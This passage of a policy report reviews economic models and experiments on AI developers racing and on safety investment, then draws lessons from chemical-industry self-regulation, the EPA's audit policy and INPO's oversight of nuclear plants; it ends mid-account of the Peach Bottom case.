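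Developers could also share the research itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. If every company immediately published all its findings about capability, none could get ahead of the others, so none would gain by hurrying. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models, and each would take account of all the danger its research added. The companies would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Under full information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team learns how capable its rival is but doesn't become more capable itself. Gan notes that real publication falls short of the ideal because it comes late, companies keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read the rest.

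Gan also estimates that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one company slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would lower the probability only to 53.6%.

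The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would go that fast. These numbers should therefore not be read as forecasts. The small benefit of safety spending also depends on the model's assumptions that half of the usual safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns.

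### When competition pays for safety

In the models so far, a developer that takes more care falls behind. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) starts instead from accidents that cost a company money. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. A travel agency, for example, might use the language model to answer customers, and its reputation would suffer if the chatbot gave bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider and the firms can each pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

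A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes from them benefit the firm but not the industry as a whole. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than they would to maximise their joint profits.

Tsoy's formulas give an estimate of how large this effect could be when two firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). A competing firm then gains about 1.67 times as much from lowering its own accident costs as it would if the two firms acted together. If doubling safety data halves these costs, and the firms do some of the training themselves, each firm uses about 29% more data than would be best for their joint profits.

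This is still less than the amount that would be best for the firms and their customers combined. In Tsoy's model, two firms always invest less than that amount, and only several firms with similar products can push investment higher. The comparison also leaves out any harm that accidents do to customers. And fiercer competition can reduce safety investment by lowering the firms' profits.

The provider, the nearest equivalent to a frontier developer, may invest too little in safety. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but it captures only part of that benefit because it has to bargain with each firm over the access fee. The main theoretical model has only one provider, so it doesn't cover races between frontier developers.

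It also covers only fairly small errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI will not let one firm drive its competitors out of the market. Another assumption is that the firm deploying the chatbot pays for its accidents, which happens only if someone notices them and blames the firm. Where these assumptions hold, competition gives firms a reason to take more care. They probably hold better for a rude chatbot than for a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, where the victims may never have dealt with the developer.

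Tsoy finds that a perfectly enforced minimum standard never lowers total safety investment, though a strict one may discourage firms from using AI. But in a similar model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation can lower total safety investment.

### Promises that someone can punish

Developers could also promise each other to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies when such promises work. It uses the race from *To regulate or not*, in which two developers compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but it can end in a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains. Developers copy whichever approach has been more successful.

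If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below 33%, developers take the risk and are better off as a group for doing so. Above 78%, they work safely without any encouragement. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if they all worked safely, but they drift towards unsafe work.

Punishing all unsafe work helps when the risk is in the middle range. When the risk is low, it also discourages gambles that are beneficial on average, and a regulator may not know how large the risk is. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise to work safely. If both promise, either can be punished for breaking the promise. A developer that refuses can work unsafely without being punished, but the other developer then stops being careful too, so refusing brings no advantage over a rival.

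In their simulations, this produces more safe work in the middle range and does not reduce risk-taking where the risk is low. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution punishes the cheat. When punishing a cheat harms the other developer as much as it harms the cheat, some developers promise to work safely and then don't, which resembles symbolic compliance.

Han and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts only the careless developer, so when they call unsafe work beneficial at low risk, they are counting only the developers' interests. If the public would also suffer, a risk worth taking for the developers might not be worth taking overall.

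The punishment also requires someone to see that a developer has worked unsafely and then slow that developer down. Here, safety effort must be visible, not just capability. It isn't obvious how a company could slow a rival, though Han and colleagues suggest damaging its public reputation.

### What people did in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned a similar race into an experiment, which they describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Each participant played a company and competed against one other participant.

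In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a risk of 30%.

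Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected more Safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and its members chose Unsafe more often than those in the other two groups.

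The payoffs may help explain why people chose Unsafe so often even at a maximum risk of 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and finish with about 110 points, with a 10% risk of losing them. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

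Fernández Domingos and Han arrived at the findings in the paper's title through exploratory analysis, after their predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that participants copied Unsafe behaviour. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a participant who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

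The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, but this association was significant in only one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction. A player's earlier choices also affect both their position in the race and their rival's behaviour, so these associations don't show what caused the next Unsafe move.

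The experiment shows that some people respond to a rival's recklessness even when the rules and risks stay the same. This fits models in which developers watch and respond to each other. It fits less well with the idea that only reckless people cut safety, since participants' taste for risk predicted little about their choices.

The experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group whose members worked alone towards the same prize. The experiment also can't show how large the effect would be in a company, where engineers, managers, lawyers and investors may be involved in a decision to skip a test, and a regulator might ask about it afterwards.

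The risk also fell entirely on the player who took it. A company whose accidents would mostly hurt other people might take more risks than these participants did, or it might take fewer because its staff were more reluctant to risk strangers' lives than the participants were to risk their own points.

After each round, the screen showed each player the other player's choice, progress and accumulated risk. No one could play Unsafe while appearing to play Safe, so the experiment could not measure how often people would do so if they had the chance.

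## The chemical industry's safety code without penalties

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, American chemical companies in the 1990s could cut corners while looking careful. Their trade association made them promise to pollute less and prevent accidents, but it did not require outside checks. Because the law made companies report their toxic emissions, researchers could later compare their conduct with their promise.

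### What members promised after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinions of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so carelessness at some companies also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

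The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that one of the association's stated reasons was to avoid costly government intervention.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but did not set a minimum amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

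Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mostly on embarrassing companies that lagged behind in front of their peers, and later began offering them help.

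### Why a code can attract the wrong companies

A better reputation for the industry benefits every chemical company, including those that do nothing to earn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can spend $1 million on cleaner plants, that this adds $3 million to the value of the industry's reputation, and that companies share this gain in proportion to their sales. A company with 40% of sales gets back $1.2 million, so it will spend the money even if no other company does. A company with 5% gets back only $150,000, so it will leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

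King and Lenox distinguish two ways this can undermine a code. In adverse selection, poor performers join for protection. A heavy polluter is more likely to face lawsuits and protests than a clean company, so it gains more from being able to say it follows accepted practice, and if nobody checks, it can join with little effort. In moral hazard, companies do less after joining because membership has eased some of the pressure on them, and they may comply only symbolically.

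Other scholars thought that a code could work without penalties. Companies might improve to avoid embarrassment, come to share the code's values, or learn better methods from each other. A heavy polluter might also join because it has the most to learn, so the presence of many polluters among the members doesn't prove bad faith. But if members joined to learn, they should improve faster than other companies after joining.

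### Who joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register where American factories have reported their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. They studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these participants owned about a third of the plants.

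King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and predicted emissions, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

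The companies that joined were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than those that did not, and they worked in dirtier branches of the industry. They also polluted more than companies of similar size in the same branch, as adverse selection would predict. But King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Members may also have produced more per worker, which would make their plants look dirty for their number of employees. There was also no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

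From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during those years.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Before 1990, association members and other companies cut their emissions at about the same rate. The table shows the change in that rate from 1990 on, in percentage points a year, calculated from their estimates.

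| | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| **Companies, allowing for lasting differences** | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| **Plants** | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| **Plants, allowing for lasting differences** | +19.3 | +10.7 |

The difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in every row. But this is not clear evidence that members slackened, because they didn't slow down after 1990. They didn't speed up as much as non-members, while the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Anything else that put more pressure on non-members in those years would produce the same pattern.

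They also think it matters that members were protecting a shared reputation. Fishermen who overfish will run out of fish whatever the public thinks of them. Chemical companies lose from their pollution mainly if it harms their reputation, so their association can help them by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its new institution. The harm may have fallen because the industry succeeded in reassuring outsiders, though memories of the crisis may also have faded.

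### Allowing for the fact that companies choose to join

Comparing members with non-members can make the programme look worse than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, or better if they join because they were going to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They also criticise the production data that King and Lenox used to help estimate plant size in earlier years, because plants reported it inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

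Their correction relies on reasons for joining that are unrelated to the plant under study. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then takes less extra work, because Dow has to do some of it anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant because of events in New Jersey, so the Louisiana plant's pollution is better evidence of the effect of membership. For analyses that included companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors, such as whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

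The method assumes that cleaning up New Jersey does not also make it much cheaper to clean up Louisiana. Statistical checks did not reject this assumption, but they can't prove it.

With the correction, members' plants emitted about 5% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% less to 12% more, so the programme may have had no effect, but it is unlikely to have reduced pollution much. Without the correction, the gap was more than 20%. Most of that larger gap therefore seems to come from which companies joined rather than what they did as members, which suggests adverse selection more than moral hazard.

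The 2013 version of the study, which covers 3,278 plants, has a less favourable result. It found that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year. The size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and the model, but neither version found an average reduction. Both versions would make the programme look worse than it was if it also led non-members to pollute less, as King and Lenox suspect it did.

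### Accidents may have fallen even though pollution did not

The same two researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Their presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reports 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year at members' plants, against 1.12 at other plants.

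Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed a factor that influenced whether companies joined but did not directly affect accidents. Federal rules force companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants, which makes the pollution code cheaper to follow and joining more attractive. They argue that the equipment for cutting these pollutants does little to prevent falls or explosions. On this basis, they estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

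That number is hard to trust. It implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. For just the accidents most relevant to the codes, the estimated rate without the programme is 6.70, but this can't be higher than the rate for all accidents. Both estimated reductions are also significant only at the 10% level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched plants with similar measured characteristics, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but how many is very uncertain.

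Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by the costs and benefits of each improvement to a company. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and less legal liability, and managers can prevent many accidents by giving safety more attention. Workers help because they are the ones who would get hurt. Cutting emissions often requires expensive equipment, and the company may gain little from it because the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the register.

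Accidents are also easier to see than emissions. Companies have to report deaths to the federal workplace safety agency, and an explosion is hard to hide from the neighbours. Anyone could look up a plant's emissions in the register, but the register did not give the plant's output, so a reader could not easily tell whether its emissions were high for its size. King and Lenox had to match the register with a business database to find out.

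If visibility and cost to the company explain the contrast, the programme should have done the most to prevent deaths. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents is about 55%, which is less than for accidents in general and not statistically significant. With only about 100 fatal accidents in the data, this is a weak test. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention a simpler explanation in their pollution study, which is that managers may have put safety first because the programme was a response to an accident.

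So the explanation is plausible but unproven. Accidents differ from emissions in how visible they are, how much they cost the company and how cheaply it can prevent them, and the two studies can't separate the effects of these differences. A better test would compare emissions of chemicals that the law limits with emissions of chemicals it doesn't. If the explanation is right, an AI industry code without penalties would probably do more to prevent the theft of a developer's models than to protect outsiders from what those models do.

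### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox concluded that a code may need "informed outsiders" who can both inspect members and punish them, as a federal regulator could in nuclear power. Responsible Care later added inspection, as *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes. The association introduced voluntary peer review in 1996 and announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

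The auditors visit headquarters and plants to check that a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and measuring its progress. They do not check emissions against a fixed limit, so a company with high emissions can pass if its management system is in order. Similarly, a reviewer who checked only whether an AI developer had followed its own safety framework could pass a developer that ran every test it promised and still released a dangerous model.

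Results are available up to 2010. In the final version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period, but serious accidents are so rare that a moderate improvement would be easy to miss.

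Certification may also have come too late to make much difference, because by then the law already required non-members to do much of what members had promised. Government rules covered 13% of the activities in the original programme in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite.

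## Self-policing under the US Clean Air Act

Under the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), companies look for their own violations of federal environmental law and report them in return for lighter penalties. The agency keeps its power to inspect and punish, whereas no public authority could punish a chemical company for ignoring its association's code. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used the programme to study when companies that promise to police themselves actually do so.

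### What a company gains by reporting itself

The EPA's policy (2000) divides a penalty into the "economic benefit", which is what the company gained by breaking the law, and the "gravity-based" part, which is everything above that. A company that meets nine conditions can avoid the whole gravity-based part, and the agency will generally not recommend criminal prosecution. In the EPA's summary of the programme (2021), the main duties are to discover the violation voluntarily, disclose it promptly, correct it quickly and prevent it from happening again.

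One of the nine conditions is that the company found the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or a compliance management system. A company that meets only the other eight avoids 75% of the gravity-based part of the penalty. The extra 25% is therefore a reward for having a system that looks for violations.

The penalty discount for self-reporting is worth little to a company that doesn't expect an inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory has saved $200,000 by breaking a rule, that correcting the violation would cost $300,000, and that the gravity-based penalty is $1 million. If inspectors find the violation, the company pays $1.5 million in all. If it reports itself and meets all nine conditions, it pays at most $500,000. A company that cares only about money will therefore report itself if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above one in three.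 If it found the violation by chance, reporting costs $750,000, and the chance of getting caught has to be above one in two. At a 20% chance, staying silent would cost $300,000 on average, less than reporting in either case.

EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes the agency as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the programme between 1995 and 2020. Violations that cause serious harm or an imminent danger don't qualify for reduced penalties, and the agency refused reductions on this ground fewer than a dozen times. Perhaps few of the disclosed violations were that serious. But a company that has caused serious harm has less reason to come forward, because it knows it will get no reduction, so the programme probably reveals least about the worst violations.

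### Companies keep their promises when inspectors are watching

Companies that disclose also promise to keep policing themselves. They set up internal compliance procedures, but these could be symbolic, adopted only to get the discount. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when such promises lead to better compliance. They used data on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, starting before the first disclosures under the policy. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the study covered hundreds of facilities and that those that committed to police themselves complied better, but only under certain conditions.

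Facilities were more likely to follow through under one condition in particular, when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. To the extent that compliance is measured by what inspectors find, this result is stronger than it looks, because frequent inspections should turn up more violations at closely watched facilities.

Facilities were also more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promise, which is a problem for regulators that hope self-policing will reform companies that comply poorly.

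Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of companies' own willingness to obey the law but can't replace enforcement that relies on deterrence. Their findings support this. If an agency accepted companies' promises and stopped inspections, it would remove one of the conditions under which companies keep those promises. It would also have no means of deterring companies with poor records, which often break their promises.

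Regulators did not inspect or threaten facilities at random, so other differences between the facilities may explain part of these results. For example, regulators may watch an industry closely because the public is worried about it, and that worry could itself make companies more careful. Regulators may also threaten the companies they already distrust.

The promises in this study were easier to check than Responsible Care's because air pollution law already defined what counted as a violation. Responsible Care's pollution code was so loose that even a strict inspector would have had trouble proving that a company had broken it. An AI developer's promise to test its models "thoroughly" has the same weakness.

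### Why watching may work better than threatening

Inspections help and threats don't, even though both rely on the fear of punishment. Short and Toffel argue that this is because some companies obey the law partly out of a belief that they should, and a regulator's methods can strengthen or weaken this motive. A manager who volunteers for self-policing may treat it as her own project, while one who signs up because of a threat may see it as a way to get the agency to leave her alone.

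The difference also makes sense for companies that care only about money. A threat made before the promise punishes a company for refusing to sign, and it may end once the company signs, even if the company then does nothing. Inspections continue after signing and raise the chance that someone will notice if the company does nothing.

Inspecting only one of two competing companies makes it more careful but leaves it exposed to a rival that cuts corners. If both expect inspections, each has better grounds to believe that the other will take care, which is most useful in a stag hunt.

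Short and Toffel's result on threats concerns how likely a company is to keep its promise to police itself, not how much self-regulation a threat produces. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 promise to police themselves without a threat, and 18 do. With a threat, another 60 promise, and 12 of these follow through. The share of promises kept drops from 90% to about 38%, but the number of companies policing themselves rises from 18 to 30. The share drops because the threat brings in reluctant companies, whose promises are less reliable, not because any company behaves worse.

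So an agency that threatens companies may get more self-regulation, but it can't rely on their promises and has to check more of them. If threats also weaken the motivation of companies that would have volunteered anyway, as Short and Toffel's explanation implies, the total could fall too. For example, if the 18 willing companies became 10, two-thirds of the gain would be lost.

### Regulators watch the volunteers less

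A company that reports itself may also get fewer visits from inspectors. An early version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a second study by the same researchers, found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had committed to self-policing. This could have undermined the programme, because scrutiny was one reason facilities kept their promises.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved, on average, both their compliance and their environmental performance. They concluded that these companies seemed to deserve lighter enforcement. An early version of the paper reports that the companies' facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

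The early version found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases and lighter scrutiny at facilities with clean records, but not at those with more problematic ones. Regulators therefore seem to have eased scrutiny only when a company's past conduct gave them reason to believe its promise.

An agency can save inspectors' time this way only if it has reliable records from earlier inspections. A new regulator has no such records and would have to watch everyone for some years before it knew whom it could watch less. An agency also can't relax its inspections too far. The factory in the example above would have reported its violation if it had expected a 40% chance of getting caught. If a clean record lowers that chance to 20%, the factory will do better to hide its next violation.

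### Cleaning up just enough to prevent a law

Factories under the Clean Air Act already had a law to obey, but companies in an unregulated industry may regulate themselves to prevent one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a contest between companies that pollute and consumers who could campaign for regulation. The companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The consumers see this and decide whether organising a campaign is worth the effort. If they organise, both sides try to influence the law, and if they don't, no law is passed.

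In a simplified version with invented numbers, each unit of clean-up is worth 1 to consumers and costs the companies 1. A campaign costs consumers 2 and the companies 1, and it ends in a law that requires 6 units. With no voluntary clean-up, consumers gain 6 − 2 = 4 by campaigning, so they campaign, and the companies lose 6 + 1 = 7.

Now suppose the companies clean up 4 units before anyone organises a campaign. A campaign would win only 2 more units and would cost 2, so it is no longer worth running. The companies have spent 4 instead of 7. They have no reason to clean up more, and if they cleaned up less, they would face the campaign.

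Maxwell and colleagues point out that these companies keep consumers out of politics by treating them better, so that consumers have less to gain from a campaign. This is the opposite of ordinary models of competition, in which an established company keeps a newcomer out by making the market less profitable for it.

How much the companies clean up depends on how strong the threat is:

| Cost of a campaign to consumers | Clean-up the law would require | Voluntary clean-up that prevents the campaign |
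|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 5 |
| **2** | 6 | 4 |
| **5** | 6 | 1 |
| **7** | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 3 | 1 |

A threat can be weak because campaigning is expensive, as in the third and fourth rows, or because the resulting law would be lax, as in the last. In either case the companies do little. They may still publicise their one unit of clean-up, so the existence of a voluntary programme doesn't show that companies feel much pressure. If AI companies make pledges to head off legislation, the pledges should likewise commit them to more when they think a strict law is likely.

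In the example, voluntary action leaves the air dirtier than the law would have, with 4 units of clean-up instead of 6. But consumers save the 2 they would have spent on a campaign, so they are no worse off, and the companies are better off by 3. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation, if it happens, makes some people better off and nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included.

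This depends on who does the campaigning. Suppose the campaigners bear the whole cost of 2 but receive only half the benefit of cleaner air, and the other half goes to people who never campaign. The campaigners would give up once the companies had cleaned up 2 units, because the remaining 4 would be worth only 2 to them, which is what campaigning costs. They end up with 1 whether they give up or win the law, but the people who never campaign get 1 instead of the 3 the law would have given them. The companies have satisfied the only people likely to campaign, at the expense of everyone else. This is a serious problem if the harm falls on people who are hard to organise, such as the future victims of an accident.

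Maxwell and colleagues tested the model using data on toxic releases in American states. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, because people who already belong to such groups are easier to mobilise. They found that companies reduced their toxic releases when the threat was greater, as the model predicts. But members of conservation groups can also sue polluters, complain to newspapers or avoid a company's products, so the companies may have responded to these pressures as well as to the prospect of a law.

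*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments that tested whether voluntary action weakens the demand for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The experiments can't show that a real bill would have passed without such a programme, but they suggest that activists and officials are not much harder to satisfy than ordinary voters.

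The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An industry association that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to admit companies it doesn't expect to improve, and to keep them when they don't. Along with the legal limits on punishing competitors, this may help explain why the chemical association never expelled anyone.

### After the threat has passed

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the companies have already cleaned up by the time consumers decide whether to campaign. Real companies often only promise to clean up. If campaigners stop after the companies promise 4 units, the companies may deliver only 1. The campaigners could start again, and in the example they would want to, because 5 units are now at stake for a cost of 2. But they would first have to find out that the companies had broken their promise, and by then legislators may have turned to other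 issues.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found a similar pattern in Europe. They studied voluntary environmental agreements in two industries and asked whether a "shadow of hierarchy", the threat of government intervention, was needed for the agreements to form and to work. The threat of legislation made the companies willing to regulate themselves. After the companies had prevented the legislation, they carried out the agreements under only weak government control.

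One industry still performed better than the other, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a similar explanation for why Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not pollution. Once the threat of regulation has faded, companies are most likely to carry out the parts of an agreement that are also profitable.

Héritier and Eckert's result fits well with Short and Toffel's. A threat can lead companies to make a promise, but it does much less to make them keep it. Someone has to keep checking that they do. A government that drops its bill in exchange for a pledge gives up its best source of pressure just as companies start deciding how much of the pledge to carry out. It would keep more of that pressure by passing a law that took effect only if companies missed a stated target, provided an outsider measured whether they had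 met it.

Even a credible threat doesn't always produce self-regulation. In a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Niclas Meyer describes the European Commission's threat to legislate for the intermodal transport industry, which moves goods by a combination of ship, rail and road. The threat was counterproductive, even though the industry found it very credible and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private rule-making.

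Such a threat can fail if companies disagree about how bad the law would be. Maxwell and colleagues' argument holds only if all the companies would rather clean up voluntarily than face regulation. If a law would suit some companies better than their rivals, perhaps because they already meet its requirements, they gain by letting negotiations fail. The carmakers Vogel describes had a similar motive once they had met California's exhaust limits. An AI developer that already does expensive safety testing might prefer a law that makes its rivals do the same.

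## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: self-regulation backed by a regulator

American nuclear operators already had a regulator when they began to police each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, inspects them and can order them to shut down. Despite this oversight, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission concluded that companies had to do more than meet the regulations, and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors.

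### Why one accident threatened every operator

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, reports in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) that utilities ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and that they cancelled 97, losing billions of dollars. The plants used essentially the same technology, so an accident at one gave people reason to doubt the others. After another meltdown, the public might not have tolerated any of them.

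The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident, also tied the companies together financially. Devanney, a commentator who rates INPO far above the NRC, says the act in effect made the operators each other's insurers, so each stood to pay for accidents at plants it did not run. The scholar Joseph Rees named his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this kind of dependence.

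Nuclear operators had more reason to take part than small chemical companies did, because a utility could lose a plant worth billions through another company's mistake. The founders also pressed utilities to join. Ellis describes membership as an ultimatum and credits William Lee of Duke Power with leading the effort. By 2015 all 26 American nuclear utilities belonged.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

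INPO has no legal authority. It inspects each plant with a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities. The team compares the plant with standards that the companies helped to write and that go beyond the NRC's minimum. In 1991 these inspections took place about every 17 months. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, written after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, gives an interval of 24 months and says an inspection lasts five to six weeks.

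The team reports to the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. The chief executive then has to face the heads of the other utilities. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an executive at NRG Energy says that chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and how they will improve. These peers are hard to fool because they run the same kind of plant, and an accident at another company's plant would hurt them too.

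A bad grade can also cost money. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' own mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power. A presentation published by the think tank CSIS lists insurance premiums among the things the grade affects. Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

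If the company still does not improve, INPO can go to the company's board, and pressure from INPO can lead to new executives or even a shutdown. The NRC is the last resort. Its inspectors at each plant read INPO's reports and check that the company has told the agency about any serious safety problem. According to the CSIS presentation, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained authority after senior executives reviewed it.

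The public does not see the reports. INPO officials told GAO that publishing them would make companies less candid and more defensive. They may well be right, but the public then has to rely on insiders to act on what they know. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, insiders knew for more than two years that something was wrong.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the plant. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what had happened in a letter to the company's directors. Austin, a Philadelphia Electric executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

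INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984, and INPO warned the chief executive about weak supervision and accountability. The inspectors returned a year later, earlier than normal, and INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. The company's managers were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive again and met him privately. The NRC was also worried. It criticised the plant's management in a report in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November. For a time the regulator also relied on persuasion, with no more success than INPO.

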